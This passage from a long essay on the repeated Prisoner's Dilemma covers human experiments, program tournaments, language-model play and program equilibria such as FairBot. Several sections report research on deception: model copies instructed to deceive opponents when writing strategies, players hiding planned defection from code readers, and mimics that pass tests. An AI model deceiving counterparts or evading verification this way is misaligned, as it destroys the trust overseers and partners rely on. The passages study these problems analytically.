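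The reputation model did not fit much better. Cooper and colleagues worked out an equilibrium in which selfish players imitate altruists for a while and stop at random. In the version they chose, which has the most cooperation, the cooperation rate starts at almost 70 per cent and falls below 10 per cent by round 5, because the remaining imitators can be trusted in round 9 only if many others have revealed themselves early. The subjects' cooperation rate, however, stayed above 50 per cent through round 9. Only 3 of the 30 pairs played entirely as the theory allows. If cooperation in the last round is also allowed, about 30 per cent of pairs fit.

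These results count against only one equilibrium, with one kind of suspected player. Cooper and colleagues accept that a different suspected type might fit better, and Fudenberg and Maskin's theorem allows many others.

In the last round, 14 of 60 moves (23 per cent) were cooperative, almost exactly the rate among practised subjects in single rounds. It looks as if people treated round 10 as a single round, and the few who cooperated would have cooperated with a stranger too. But the two rates come from different groups, so we can't tell from them whether the same kind of person cooperated in both.

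### When a partner's record comes out

Cox and colleagues tested the theory by removing the uncertainty that a reputation depends on. They had 264 students at Ohio State University play ten-round games in which one player moved first in every round. The second-mover decided in advance how to answer cooperation and defection, so the researchers could see whether that player would have returned cooperation even when the first-mover defected. The payoffs were T = 12, R = 7, P = 4 and S = 0.

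Each student played five games against different partners and then five more against new ones. Before the second set, some pairs learned that each player would see everything the other had done in the first set. In the remaining sessions, only the second-mover saw the first-mover's record. The students didn't know during the first five games that their records would be shown, so they had no reason to make them look good.

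A second-mover whose record shows late defections can no longer be mistaken for a tit-for-tat player. According to the theory, revealing such records should end cooperation with these players, or at least not increase cooperation overall.

| | First five games | Last five, second-mover's record hidden | Last five, second-mover's record shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-movers who cooperate | about 43% | 53.4% | 60.9% |
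| Second-movers who would return cooperation | about 57% | 67.5% | 73.1% |

The evidence for an increase is weaker than it looks in the table. A gap this large between the two kinds of session would arise by chance about one time in eight for first-movers (p = 0.126) and one in seven for second-movers (p = 0.141). In their main text, Cox and colleagues report one-sided tests, which are more favourable to an increase, with p-values of 0.063 and 0.071. The safer conclusion is that showing the records did not reduce cooperation, which the theory does not easily explain.

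Distrustful first-movers, those who had usually defected in round 1, changed the most. Once they could see second-movers' records, 19 of 26 switched to usually cooperating, compared with 10 of 31 among those who could not see the records. Cooperative records made first-movers more trusting, but uncooperative records did not make them less trusting.

The second-movers' behaviour is harder to interpret. Of those who had defected from the start or imitated tit-for-tat in the first set, only 10 of 38 became plain defectors in the second when the records were open, and 11 of 37 did when the second-movers' records stayed hidden. Cox and colleagues treat the first figure as strong evidence against reputation-building, but since the two figures are similar, most of the change to plain defection had nothing to do with revealing the records.

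Their own explanation is that people guess how long a partner will stick to tit-for-tat and plan around that guess, without asking what the partner is guessing about them. Even a gloomy guess then supports a lot of cooperation. Take the 100-round game with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 and simultaneous moves, and suppose a player thinks the partner is equally likely to start defecting in any round. Cooperating once more loses the player 1 point now, and gains it 2 in the next round if the partner is still cooperating then. With k rounds left, counting the present one, the chance of this is (k − 2)/k. Cooperating is better when

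2(k − 2)/k > 1,

which means when k is greater than 4. The player therefore cooperates through round 96, although it is certain that the partner will defect sooner or later.

On this account, a record of a partner cooperating for eight rounds and then defecting is reassuring, because a player who reads it can expect eight rounds of cooperation.

### Learning to defect a little earlier

Practice seems to move people towards backward induction only slowly. In an experiment by Selten and Stoecker (1986), subjects played 25 ten-round games, and cooperation broke down earlier in the game as they gained experience. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel published a meta-analysis of such experiments in 2018. Cox and colleagues, citing a 2014 version of that work, report that players learn to return cooperation up to some chosen round and defect from then on, and that this round moves towards the start only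 very slowly from one game to the next.

Kagel and McGee (2014) studied players' reasoning by having teams of two play each other and recording the teammates' discussions. Teams tried to guess when their opponents would defect so that they could defect one round earlier. They did not consider that their opponents might be doing the same, and no one appeared to be trying to pass for an irrational player. With experience, the teams cooperated more, even as they talked more about when the other side would defect.

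People thus seem to apply backward induction one step at a time. Each step gains them little and depends on what others currently do, so they have no reason to go straight to defecting in round 1.

### A tournament of 100-round programs

Programs can show the same process without any doubt about what each player intended. In 2011 a reader of the forum LessWrong invited others to submit programs for a Prisoner's Dilemma of exactly 100 rounds, with T = 7, R = 4, P = 1 and S = 0. The programs saw each other's moves but not each other's code. The organiser received 21 different entries and added one that moved at random. Each program played every other program once.

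Nobody submitted naive tit-for-tat. The closest entry copied the opponent's last move except for a one-in-two-million chance of cooperating anyway, which its author added only to make it unique. It was one of six programs that never defected first, even at the end. Seven others were written to defect unprovoked only in round 100, three from round 99, and one from round 98. Four people submitted the same program, which always defected.

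The next table gives a program's score in one match if both sides play tit-for-tat until their first planned defection and then defect to the end.

| First planned defection | Opponent never defects first | Opponent defects in round 100 | Opponent defects from round 99 | Opponent defects from round 98 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 400 | 396 | 393 | 390 |
| Round 100 | 403 | 397 | 393 | 390 |
| Round 99 | 400 | 400 | 394 | 390 |
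| Round 98 | 397 | 397 | 397 | 391 |

It is always best to defect one round before the opponent does, or in round 100 if the opponent is a naive tit-for-tat player. Entrants did not know whom they would face, and some guessed that most of the others would defect in the last round. Acting on that guess hurts the tit-for-tat player too, which scores 393 against an opponent that defects a round too early and 396 against one that knows to wait until round 100.

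The winner defected from round 99, the runner-up from round 100, and the third-place program from round 98. None of the six programs that never defected first reached the top five. The score differences among these programs were small compared with the penalty for never cooperating. Variants of tit-for-tat averaged 7,197 points, while mutual cooperation in every round of every match would have scored 8,400. The constant defector lost no match but scored only 3,174 and finished in the bottom two.

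Two of the programs that were written to defect from round 99 also defected once or more in the middle of the game to test whether the opponent would retaliate. These tests lost them points, because some of the other programs answered a single defection by defecting for the rest of the match. The person who wrote one of the two had not expected any program to be so unforgiving.

The organiser also ran an evolutionary version, in which a program's score determined how many copies of it played in the next generation. In the longest run, which included 11 programs from readers of another site, only three programs were left after 600 generations. Two defected from round 99 and the third from round 98. The third then became the majority, with 1,374 copies after generation 1,000 against 625 for the other two together. It spread because it scores 397 against a program that defects from round 99,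 while that program scores only 394 against a copy of itself (see the table).

Over hundreds of generations, selection moved the first defection back from round 100 to round 98. It stopped there because nobody had submitted a program that defected from round 97, which would have beaten the one that defected from round 98.

### Language models in ten-round games

In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 language models from seven developers on 38 games. Most games lasted ten rounds, and the prompt gave the total number of rounds and the current round number. It also contained the payoffs and all earlier moves, with neutral letters in place of "cooperate" and "defect". It did not describe the other player's strategy.

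Nine of the more capable models played only against fixed programs, including tit-for-tat, grim trigger, constant cooperation and constant defection. The other 16, mostly cheaper ones, also played each other and copies of themselves. The table gives the share of cooperative moves in selected rounds of the ten-round cooperation games.

| Model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
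| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 70.8% | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 68.9% | 58.9% | 58.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 66.7% | 60.9% | 32.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9% | 67.2% | 54.1% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.7% | 66.2% | 47.1% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4% | 2.7% | 1.3% | 0.5% |

Affonso compares the 56.9 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 with the 10 to 20 per cent of people who typically cooperate in the last round of a ten-round game, but the two figures measure different things. The model's figure pools Prisoner's Dilemmas with public-goods games and other social dilemmas. In two of the four Prisoner's Dilemmas, 2R is not greater than T + S, so taking turns to exploit each other does at least as well as steady cooperation. The model's figure also includes games against opponents that always defect, where hardly anyone would still be cooperating by round 10.

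The change in the cooperation rate from round 9 to round 10 is more informative than the rate itself. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated about as often in round 10 as in round 9, so knowing that the game was about to end had no visible effect on it. A naive tit-for-tat player would show a similar pattern against this mix of opponents. It would always cooperate in round 1, cooperate less often after the first defections, and show no drop at the end. Over all rounds, the model cooperated 92.8 per cent of the time after the other player had cooperated and 4.5 per cent after a defection.

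Gemini 3 Pro cooperated as much in round 9 as before and never cooperated in round 10. Affonso likens this to the reputation-building described by Kreps and colleagues, but it looks more like the best reply to a tit-for-tat player. In the Kreps model, a player who mimics tit-for-tat to build a reputation would already have defected in round 9, the second-to-last.

Affonso also charts how often each model cooperated with each fixed program in the standard Prisoner's Dilemma. The models that generally returned cooperation often cooperated with tit-for-tat, while those that nearly always defected did so against tit-for-tat too. Over 10 rounds with that game's payoffs (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0), a model that always cooperates with tit-for-tat gets 30 points, and so does the program. A model that defects only in round 10 gets 32 and leaves the program with 27. One that always defects, as GPT-5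 Nano nearly did, gets 14 and leaves the program with 9. GPT-5 Nano's reasoning often mentioned equilibrium and what was optimal, but its play would earn less than half of the 32 points available against tit-for-tat.

The experiment provides less evidence about how models from different developers would play together. The nine more capable models never played each other, so Claude Opus 4.6, for example, never faced Gemini 3 Pro. Among the other 16, cooperative models cooperated less when paired with models that defected, and most cooperated no more with other models than with copies of themselves.

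Successive models from the same developer can also play very differently. Across all the cooperation games, OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini cooperated 50.3 per cent of the time and its later GPT-5 Nano 1.5 per cent. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperated 8.3 per cent of the time and its later Gemini 3 Flash 56.8 per cent. A responder that had carefully studied one version could therefore be badly wrong about its successor. For the same reason, these results may not hold for models released since Affonso's paper appeared in April 2026.

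The individual figures also rest on few games. Each of the nine more capable models played each fixed program only once per game, and the last-round rate for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from 72 games. The small sample matters little for the contrast with Gemini 3 Pro, which cooperated in none of 61 last rounds, because the gap is so large. But there are too few games for a difference of a few points between two Claude models to be meaningful.

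### Why anyone cooperates in the last round

People cooperate partly because some of them like to return cooperation. Reuben and Suetens (2012) let second-movers choose one move to use if the current round was the last and another to use if it was not. Those who cooperated only if more rounds would follow were protecting a reputation. According to Cox and colleagues, they made up between a third and two thirds of the second-movers who cooperated. The rest were willing to return cooperation even when they knew the round was the last.

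The wording of the prompt is an obvious possible explanation for how language models play. Affonso used neutral letters for the options and shuffled their order, which rules out the simplest effects, such as a preference for the word "cooperate" or for whichever option comes first. Affonso also planned to vary the cover story, the stated goal and the model's assigned personality, but did not run these tests at scale.

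Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, found that reframing a bluffing game raised GPT-4o-mini's rate of bluffing from 8 per cent to at least 65 per cent, while Claude Haiku's stayed near 59 per cent. Testing a model with a single prompt therefore can't show how stable its last move is, and finding that one model is stable is no evidence that another will be.

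Pechon-Elkins and Chun also had models play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which cooperation stayed between 89 and 95 per cent through the 15th and last round. The models did not know how many rounds there would be, so these rates do not show how they would play a known last round. The paper first compared their play with the backward-induction prediction for a known end, but its corrected version withdraws the comparison. The correction also addresses a software fault that had replaced some models' empty answers with fixed moves. Affonso discarded unreadable answers, which made up less than 1 per cent of the total.

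Affonso leaves open the possibility that the Claude models aren't inclined to use backward induction. That could explain cooperation in round 9, but defecting in round 10 takes no induction. A player only has to identify the last round and compare two payoffs. The prompt made the last round easy to identify, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose cooperation nearly halved between rounds 9 and 10, evidently identified it at least some of the time. It would be odd if Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had both failed to.

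A settled preference for returning cooperation seems the more likely explanation, though there is little direct evidence for it. Claude Opus 4.6 used the word "fairness" 4.7 times per 1,000 words of its reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro 1.4 times and GPT-5 Nano 0.2 times, and the Claude models' reasoning still cited fairness and mutual benefit in the last round. But training may have shaped the models' words and moves separately, so the words may not explain the moves. Affonso suspects that the preference comes from Anthropic training its models on written principles, but says that the data can't establish the cause.

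If the model cooperated out of preference, the preference was conditional, since it hardly ever cooperated after a defection. It could have the disposition a tit-for-tat player needs, which is to return the other side's second-to-last move even when the other side is about to defect. It could also have Sen's assurance ranking, under which a player prefers to cooperate in the last round only if it expects its partner to do the same. The experiment's results fit both dispositions, because none of the fixed programs that Affonso describes was built to cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the tenth, and the models had no warning that any opponent would. Only the first disposition would lead a player to return a paperclip maximiser's cooperation from round 99 when the maximiser is certain to defect in round 100.

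## Cooperation in the last round when each player can read the other

A responder that has verified that the other player uses naive tit-for-tat still defects in round 100, because tit-for-tat answers each move one round later and no round follows. *Response to Partial Tit-for-Tat Strategies* considers strategies that copy the opponent's previous move only with a certain probability, and these too can get a self-interested, rational opponent to cooperate on every move except the last. To protect itself in round 100, the tit-for-tat player would need to make its move depend on the responder's move in that same round.

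The players move simultaneously, so neither can wait to see what the other does. Each could commit to a rule that makes its move depend on the other's, but Kalai and colleagues show that such rules can fail to determine a single outcome. If both players commit to matching the other's move, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both consistent with the rules. If one commits to matching and the other to mismatching, no pair of moves is consistent with them. Two shops have the same problem if each advertises a price of $500 and promises to undercut any competitor by $50.

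Players can cooperate in the last round if each player's move depends on whatever produces the other's move. Suppose both players hand their decisions to computer programs, and each program receives the other's source code before play. Each program can then work out what the other will do and take it into account before either has moved. A program equilibrium is a pair of such programs in which neither player gains by submitting a different one. Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term in 2004, although R. Preston McAfee and J. V. Howard had described the simplest example in the 1980s.

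The three constructions that have received the most attention were designed for a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, which is what remains after 99 rounds.

### Cooperating only with an exact copy

Tennenholtz's program compares the other program's text with its own. If the two are identical, it cooperates, and otherwise it defects.

If both sides submit this program, both cooperate and get 2. If one side submits anything else, the program defects against it and that side gets at most 1, so neither gains by switching. The program also never cooperates with a defector, because it cooperates only with its copy, which always cooperates back.

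The program checks only the text, though, not what the code does. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, points out that adding a comment to one copy makes both defect. Writing one copy in C++ and the other in Python has the same effect. The programmer could include a list of other acceptable programs, but would have to think of every suitable partner in advance.

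### Cooperating when there is a proof

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies a program called FairBot, which searches for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds one and otherwise defects. The proofs use Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers that can also be used to reason about programs.

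FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates and defects against one that always defects. Two FairBots also cooperate with each other, which is harder to see. Each seems to be waiting for proof that the other will cooperate, so one might expect both proof searches to fail. When Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what two FairBots would do, none of them at first gave both the right answer and a valid reason.

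The reason is Löb's theorem, a result in logic. The theorem is that if a formal system can prove the conditional "if this statement has a proof, then it is true", it can also prove the statement itself. This is surprising because the conditional sounds harmless. Critch's example is the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture in mathematics. If arithmetic could prove "if the Riemann hypothesis is provable, then it is true", it could prove the Riemann hypothesis.

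For two FairBots, the statement to prove is that both cooperate. The argument has four steps:

1. Suppose this statement has a proof. Then there is also a proof that the first FairBot cooperates and a proof that the second one does.
2. Each FairBot will find the proof about the other, so each will cooperate.
3. Therefore, if the statement has a proof, it is true. This follows directly from the two programs' code, so arithmetic can prove it.
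4. By Löb's theorem, arithmetic can prove that both cooperate. Both FairBots find the proof and cooperate.

FairBot searches only for a proof that the other player cooperates, and defects if it finds none, so no parallel argument leads to mutual defection.

Two FairBots are also in equilibrium. FairBot cooperates only after proving that the other program will cooperate, so if arithmetic proves nothing false, no program can get 3 points from it. The most a program can get from it is 2, which another FairBot does get. The two FairBots need not be written in the same language, and often need not use the same axioms.

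A real program cannot search through infinitely many proofs, so Critch studies a FairBot that considers only proofs up to a certain number of characters. If the limit is too low, it finds no proof that its opponent will cooperate, and it defects. Critch proves a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length and uses it to show that two such FairBots cooperate once the limit is high enough. The result also covers two different programs, as long as each cooperates whenever it finds a short enough proof that the other will cooperate, and each allows longer proofs when the opponent's program is longer.

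FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although it could safely defect and score one point more. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that the other program would defect against a constant defector. This second proof uses slightly stronger axioms, which add the assumption that arithmetic is consistent. PrudentBot needs this assumption to prove that FairBot would defect, because an inconsistent system proves everything, including that a constant defector cooperates. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and defects against the constant cooperator.

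All these programs defect when they can't find the proof they need, even if the other program would have cooperated. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) gives the example of a large neural network, whose output may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about.

### Cooperating after a simulation

A program could avoid proofs by running the other program and copying its answer, but if both programs do this, each keeps running the other and neither ever gives an answer.

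Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, solves this with a program that cooperates outright with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates the other program playing against it and copies that program's move.

Suppose both sides submit this program with ε at 5 per cent. Each run has a 5 per cent chance of cooperating outright and a 95 per cent chance of starting another run. Eventually one run cooperates outright. The run that started it copies this answer, and so on back to the first, so both sides always cooperate. On average this takes 1/ε runs, or 20.

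Oesterheld compares the program to tit-for-tat. The program's outright cooperation corresponds to tit-for-tat's friendly first move, and copying the simulated answer corresponds to copying the opponent's previous move. Tit-for-tat can only copy moves from real rounds, so it can't respond to an opponent's last move. The program can, because it simulates earlier rounds before it makes its only real move.

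A constant defector gets 3 points with probability ε and 1 point otherwise, which averages 1 + 2ε. Cooperating earns 2, so defecting gains nothing as long as ε is at most ½. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, gives a limit of ⅔ for a game with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. A smaller ε leaves the program less exposed to defectors but makes it slower. When ε is 1 per cent, it needs 100 runs on average, and the forum post *A failed solution to open-source game theory* lists long running times among its weaknesses.

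The method also fails with more than two players. A program with two opponents starts 2 − 2ε new simulations on average, and each of those does the same, so the expected number keeps growing when ε is below ½.

| Program | What it examines | When it cooperates | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy-only program | The other program's text | The text is identical to its own | Any difference in wording |
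| FairBot | What the code implies | It can prove the other will cooperate | Code too complex for a proof |
| PrudentBot | What the code implies, including its reply to a defector | It can also prove the other would punish defection | Code too complex for either proof |
| Simulating program | The result of running the code | The simulated opponent cooperates, or with probability ε | Long running times, several opponents |

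In the 2022 note, Oesterheld asks what happens when the two sides choose different constructions. The copy-only program and each of the others defect against each other. FairBot and the simulating program cooperate. The simulating program cooperates whenever FairBot does, so a proof that the simulating program cooperates would make FairBot cooperate, which would make the proof's conclusion true. Löb's theorem applies as before.

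PrudentBot needs a small adjustment because the simulating program sometimes cooperates with a constant defector. Oesterheld's adjusted PrudentBot accepts a proof that the other program punishes a defector with at least a required probability. If PrudentBot requires 95 per cent and the simulating program has an ε of 10 per cent, the simulating program punishes only 90 per cent of the time, so PrudentBot defects even though both programmers wanted to cooperate.

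### Full cooperation for 100 rounds

To use FairBot in the 100-round game, each side can submit a program that plays tit-for-tat through round 99. In round 100, the program cooperates if its opponent cooperated in round 99 and there is a proof that the opponent will cooperate in round 100 given the moves so far. Otherwise it defects.

Two such programs cooperate for 99 rounds and then face each other as FairBots. Both cooperate again, so each side ends with 200 points.

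Neither side can do better by submitting a different program. In round 100 the other side can no longer get 3 points; it gets at most 2 if it cooperated in round 99 and at most 1 if it did not. Defecting in rounds 99 and 100 earns 3 + 1 points, the same total as the 2 + 2 from cooperating in both. Starting to defect any earlier lowers the total. The condition about round 99 is necessary because without it a program could defect in round 99, cooperate in round 100 and end with 201 points instead of 200.

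The tie in the last two rounds is a weakness because a side loses nothing by defecting. The program can remove the tie by also requiring proof in round 99 that the other program will cooperate in both remaining rounds. Defecting in those two rounds then brings 1 + 1 = 2 instead of 4.

The earlier argument for constant defection relied on a player being able to change its last cooperative move without affecting the other player's moves. That is impossible here because a player that wants a different last move must submit a different program, which the other program reads and may respond to differently.

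Critch imagines two FairBots running in separate rooms and printing their answers at the same time. Neither printed answer causes the other, so from a purely causal point of view each program could gain a point by printing "defect". But no program can defect while FairBot cooperates with it. A causal decision theorist can still submit FairBot, because the choice of program affects what the other program reads.

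Compared with one-way verification, the tit-for-tat player gains 2 points, from 198 to 200, and the responder loses 1, from 201 to 200. A responder that can read the player might therefore prefer to remain unreadable. If the player still plays naive tit-for-tat when it can't find a proof, the responder gets 201. If the player uses the program that requires proof in rounds 99 and 100, it will defect in both rounds against an unreadable responder. The responder can foresee this, so it does best to defect from round 98 on, which gives it 199 points and the player 196. The responder would get 1 point more by letting itself be read. By requiring proof instead of playing naive tit-for-tat, the player risks 2 points for a chance to gain 2.

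Against naive tit-for-tat, the responder's program determines the outcome of round 100. A FairBot would cooperate because it can prove that tit-for-tat will, and each side would end with 200. A PrudentBot would find that naive tit-for-tat does not punish a defection in that round, so it would defect, and the final score would again be 201 to 198.

### Unequal agreements

Programs that read each other can support many outcomes besides equal cooperation. Kalai and colleagues prove this for commitment devices in general, meaning anything, such as a program or a lawyer, that chooses a player's move in response to the other player's device.

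Their illustration is a divorce in which each spouse can be cooperative or aggressive, with the payoffs of a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each can hire a tough lawyer, who is always aggressive, or a flexible one, who cooperates only with another flexible lawyer. Hiring a flexible lawyer is never worse than the alternatives and is sometimes better, so both hiring one is an equilibrium, in which they cooperate. A spouse can also act without a lawyer, in which case the other side's lawyer doesn't learn in advance what that spouse will do.

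The commitment folk theorem extends this to every two-player game with finitely many strategies. For each such game, some set of voluntary commitment devices has equilibria that achieve every feasible pair of average payoffs in which each player gets at least its minimax payoff. In this Prisoner's Dilemma, the minimax payoff is 1 point per round.

Some of these payoffs require the players to choose between outcomes by lottery. In the proof, each player submits a number between 0 and 1 along with the rest of its device. The devices add the two numbers and keep only the part after the decimal point. If either player picks its number at random, the result is random whatever the other picks, so neither can rig the lottery.

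In the 100-round game, the players can divide up the rounds instead. Suppose each program follows an agreed schedule if the other program is its agreed counterpart, and defects throughout otherwise. Then any schedule that gives each player at least 100 points is an equilibrium.

| Schedule | First player's total | Second player's total |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate in all 100 rounds | 200 | 200 |
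| First player defects alone in 20 rounds, both cooperate in 80 | 220 | 160 |
| First player defects alone in 50 rounds, both cooperate in 50 | 250 | 100 |
| Both defect in all 100 rounds | 100 | 100 |

With mutual reading, one side can get at most 250, compared with 248 under one-way verification. The one-sided defections no longer have to come first. They can come at any point because the programs settle the whole schedule before round 1.

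Because there are so many equilibria, the two sides need a way to settle on one. If one side submits a program for the 220–160 schedule and the other a program for equal cooperation, the programs don't match, and both defect for 100 rounds. Kalai and colleagues compare this to a buyer and a seller in an estate agent's office full of contracts, where a sale goes through only if both sign the same one. They find it hard to imagine the two choosing the same contract without communication, but think it fairly likely if they can talk, even if nothing they say is binding.

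A program like FairBot makes coordination easier, because it cooperates with any partner whose cooperation it can prove. It also rules out the more unequal schedules, since no partner can score more than 2 points against it in a round.

### Two tournaments with visible code

In a 2013 tournament, programs playing the Prisoner's Dilemma received each other's source code. Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, reports that attempts to analyse the code failed so badly that the top three programs ignored it and played at random. The organisers of a 2014 follow-up built simulation into the programming language, so that an entrant could run the opponent safely without having to handle an endless regress.

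The 2013 result shows how hard it was to analyse arbitrary code, but it doesn't contradict the theory of program equilibrium. FairBot does well against programs whose cooperation it can prove. The theory doesn't imply that it will win in a field of programs written without such proofs in mind.

### Language models that read and write strategies

Language models can also read a program and estimate what it will do without proving anything. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested this on 239 strategies from a public library of programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. They gave a model each program's code, asked it to predict whether the program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates, and then ran the program to check the prediction.

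The researchers repeated the test with the class names replaced, and again with every name in the code scrambled, to check that the models weren't just recognising famous strategies by name.

| Model | Original names | Class names replaced | All names scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.6% | 84.2% | 83.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3, reasoning step by step | 86.3% | 87.6% | 81.7% |
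| GPT-4.1, reasoning step by step | 85.1% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| Mistral Small, reasoning step by step | 79.7% | 80.1% | 73.9% |
| Mistral Small, answering directly | 40.2% | 47.3% | 41.5% |

For comparison, suppose the responder in round 100 cooperates only if it predicts that the player will, and its predictions are correct with probability q. The player gets 2q on average by cooperating and 3(1 − q) + q by defecting, so cooperating is better when q is above 75 per cent. The best models in the table are well above this threshold, and newer ones may be more accurate.

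But the test was easier than reading an opponent before round 100. The library's programs were written to play the game, not to mislead someone reading the code, whereas a player that planned to defect would have reason to hide it. The models also had to predict only how a program treats a constant cooperator. FairBot, tit-for-tat and an unconditional cooperator all cooperate with one, although they respond differently to a defector. The models were less accurate with programs that use randomness.

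Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had a language model, Kimi K2, write programs. Two copies of the model played ten matches of ten rounds each, submitting a new program for every match. Each program could read its opponent's code while running. Before writing a new program, the model could study the opponent's previous one and the results so far. The researchers told some copies only to maximise their score, some to do so without deception or exploitation, and some to deceive where it helped.

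The programs made the most use of their opponent's code in the first match. After that they used it much less and became simpler, and most ended up as variants of tit-for-tat. The language models writing the programs still read and responded to the opponent's earlier submissions. Another language model, acting as judge, classed only 9.9 per cent of the later programs as unrelated to those submissions.

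A tit-for-tat program can't respond to a defection in round 10, but the model that submitted it can respond in the next match. Reading the other program was therefore less necessary than it would be in a single game with a known end, so the programs' return to tit-for-tat is weak evidence of what models would submit for such a game.

The copies told to deceive tried to exploit their opponents most often and were the only ones that feinted more than rarely, but they did not score much better than their opponents. When the researchers calculated how a mixed population would evolve, either the non-deceptive or the deceptive copies could become a stable majority in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so visible code did not reliably eliminate deception.

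### Strategies written in prose

Glass uses documents in ordinary language instead of programs. Each player submits a short description of its strategy, and a language model reads both descriptions and determines what each strategy implies.

The game is a version of the dictator game in which one player, the dictator, either keeps all 60 units of money or shares them equally, and the other has no say. Each pair plays twice, swapping roles. A player's payoff in each round is the logarithm of one plus the amount it receives, so each extra unit adds less than the one before. Together, the two rounds form a Prisoner's Dilemma. In total, a player gets 7.55 by taking from someone who shares, 6.87 if both share, 4.11 if both take and 3.43 by sharing with someone who takes.

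Glass entered nine strategies, each of which met every other strategy and a copy of itself. Claude Opus 4.6 made the decisions.

| Strategy | Rule | Total score |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror | Share only with those who would share with this strategy | 59.06 |
| Cooperation coalition | Share only with cooperative strategies that are not too generous | 59.01 |
| Chivalry | Treat others as they would treat an unconditional cooperator | 57.65 |
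| Generous | Always share | 48.08 |
| Selfish | Always take | 40.43 |

The other four strategies, all conditional, scored between 52.86 and 56.30.

A player gives up little by sharing under these payoffs, but Glass also varied how much sharing was worth. One value tested is close to the point where the game has the same structure as the payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0. Near that point, the model of how strategies spread still favours a cooperative population led by Mirror, with almost no unconditional takers. These results depend on the nine strategies Glass chose, and a different set could produce a different ranking.

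Mirror resembles FairBot, but no theorem establishes what it does against a copy of itself. Its rule allows both copies to share or both to take. The language model chose to share, which Glass attributes to the model and not to the strategy. With a different model, two Mirrors could take from each other.

To test how much the decisions depended on the model, Glass had two others decide the same 81 cases. GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with Claude Opus 4.6 in 79 cases, and Claude Fable 5 agreed with it in 78, although safety filters blocked eight of Fable 5's decisions and Claude Opus 4.8 made those instead. The disagreements concerned borderline questions, such as whether a strategy was too generous towards takers. This suggests that current models interpret short, openly written strategies in much the same way, but it doesn't show that they could recognise the deception in a document written to mislead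 them.

Players that understood each other's strategies did not always cooperate, even when both strategies were meant to encourage cooperation. Cooperation coalition takes from unconditional cooperators because their generosity rewards takers. Chivalry takes from anyone who would take from unconditional cooperators. When the two met, the model applied both documents correctly, and each player took from the other. Each got 4.11 instead of 6.87 because the strategies differ on how to treat a third party, the unconditional cooperator.

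The design also guarantees that every strategy matches its document, because the players make no further decisions after submitting their documents. None of them can promise to share and then take, and a tit-for-tat player in this position would face no temptation in rounds 98, 99 and 100. Outside such a tournament, a player could publish Mirror's document and follow a different strategy, so the other side would have to examine the player as well as the document.

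## How differences in values and architecture weaken verification

To verify that the other player plays naive tit-for-tat, a responder needs access to whatever produces that player's moves and must be able to interpret what it finds there. It also needs assurance that the process it inspected will still be making the moves in round 100, and a test that mimics cannot pass.

Any of these can be missing while the others are in place. A player that hands over ten million lines of tangled code gives access but little understanding. A player that publishes short, clear code can still replace it before round 98, the first round in which breaking tit-for-tat would gain it a point. And if a responder defects once in mid-game to see what happens, a player that only mimics tit-for-tat will also pass the test.

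Even players who can see each other's intentions may doubt that those intentions will be carried out. Nigel Howard, probably the first to study such players systematically, let them choose rules instead of moves. In one of his games, Column chooses a rule for answering Row's move, and Row decides how to answer each of Column's possible rules. Mutual cooperation is then an equilibrium, in which Column imitates Row and Row cooperates only if Column is an imitator. But choosing a rule here means forming an intention that the other player can see, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks why anyone should expect a player to keep that intention if ignoring it would be beneficial. Peter Danielson avoided this question by treating players as computer programs. A program has no intention to abandon, so the other player can rely on its rule as long as nobody replaces the program.

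The responder can't tell a mimic from a genuine player by its moves until the last round, when the responder has no decisions left to make. McClennen (1988), in *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice*, compares Gauthier's constrained maximisers with straightforward maximisers, who always do whatever is best for them at the time. He expects both to play tit-for-tat in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, but only a constrained maximiser will also cooperate in the last round of a finite game, if it expects the other player to be one too.

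McClennen also describes an arrangement that makes inspection unnecessary. A referee shows each player the other's choice, lets both revise as often as they like, and carries out the choices only when neither player makes further changes. Neither can then defect while the other cooperates, so even a straightforward maximiser cooperates. The referee could secure cooperation in round 100, but the two sides would have to verify the referee instead of each other.

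### Different values

Humanity and the paperclip maximiser differ in both values and architecture, the machinery that turns a player's goals into moves, and the two differences cause separate problems. Players can also differ in only one of these. Two copies of one program differ only in values if one is set to count lives and the other paperclips, while two unrelated programs that both count paperclips differ only in architecture.

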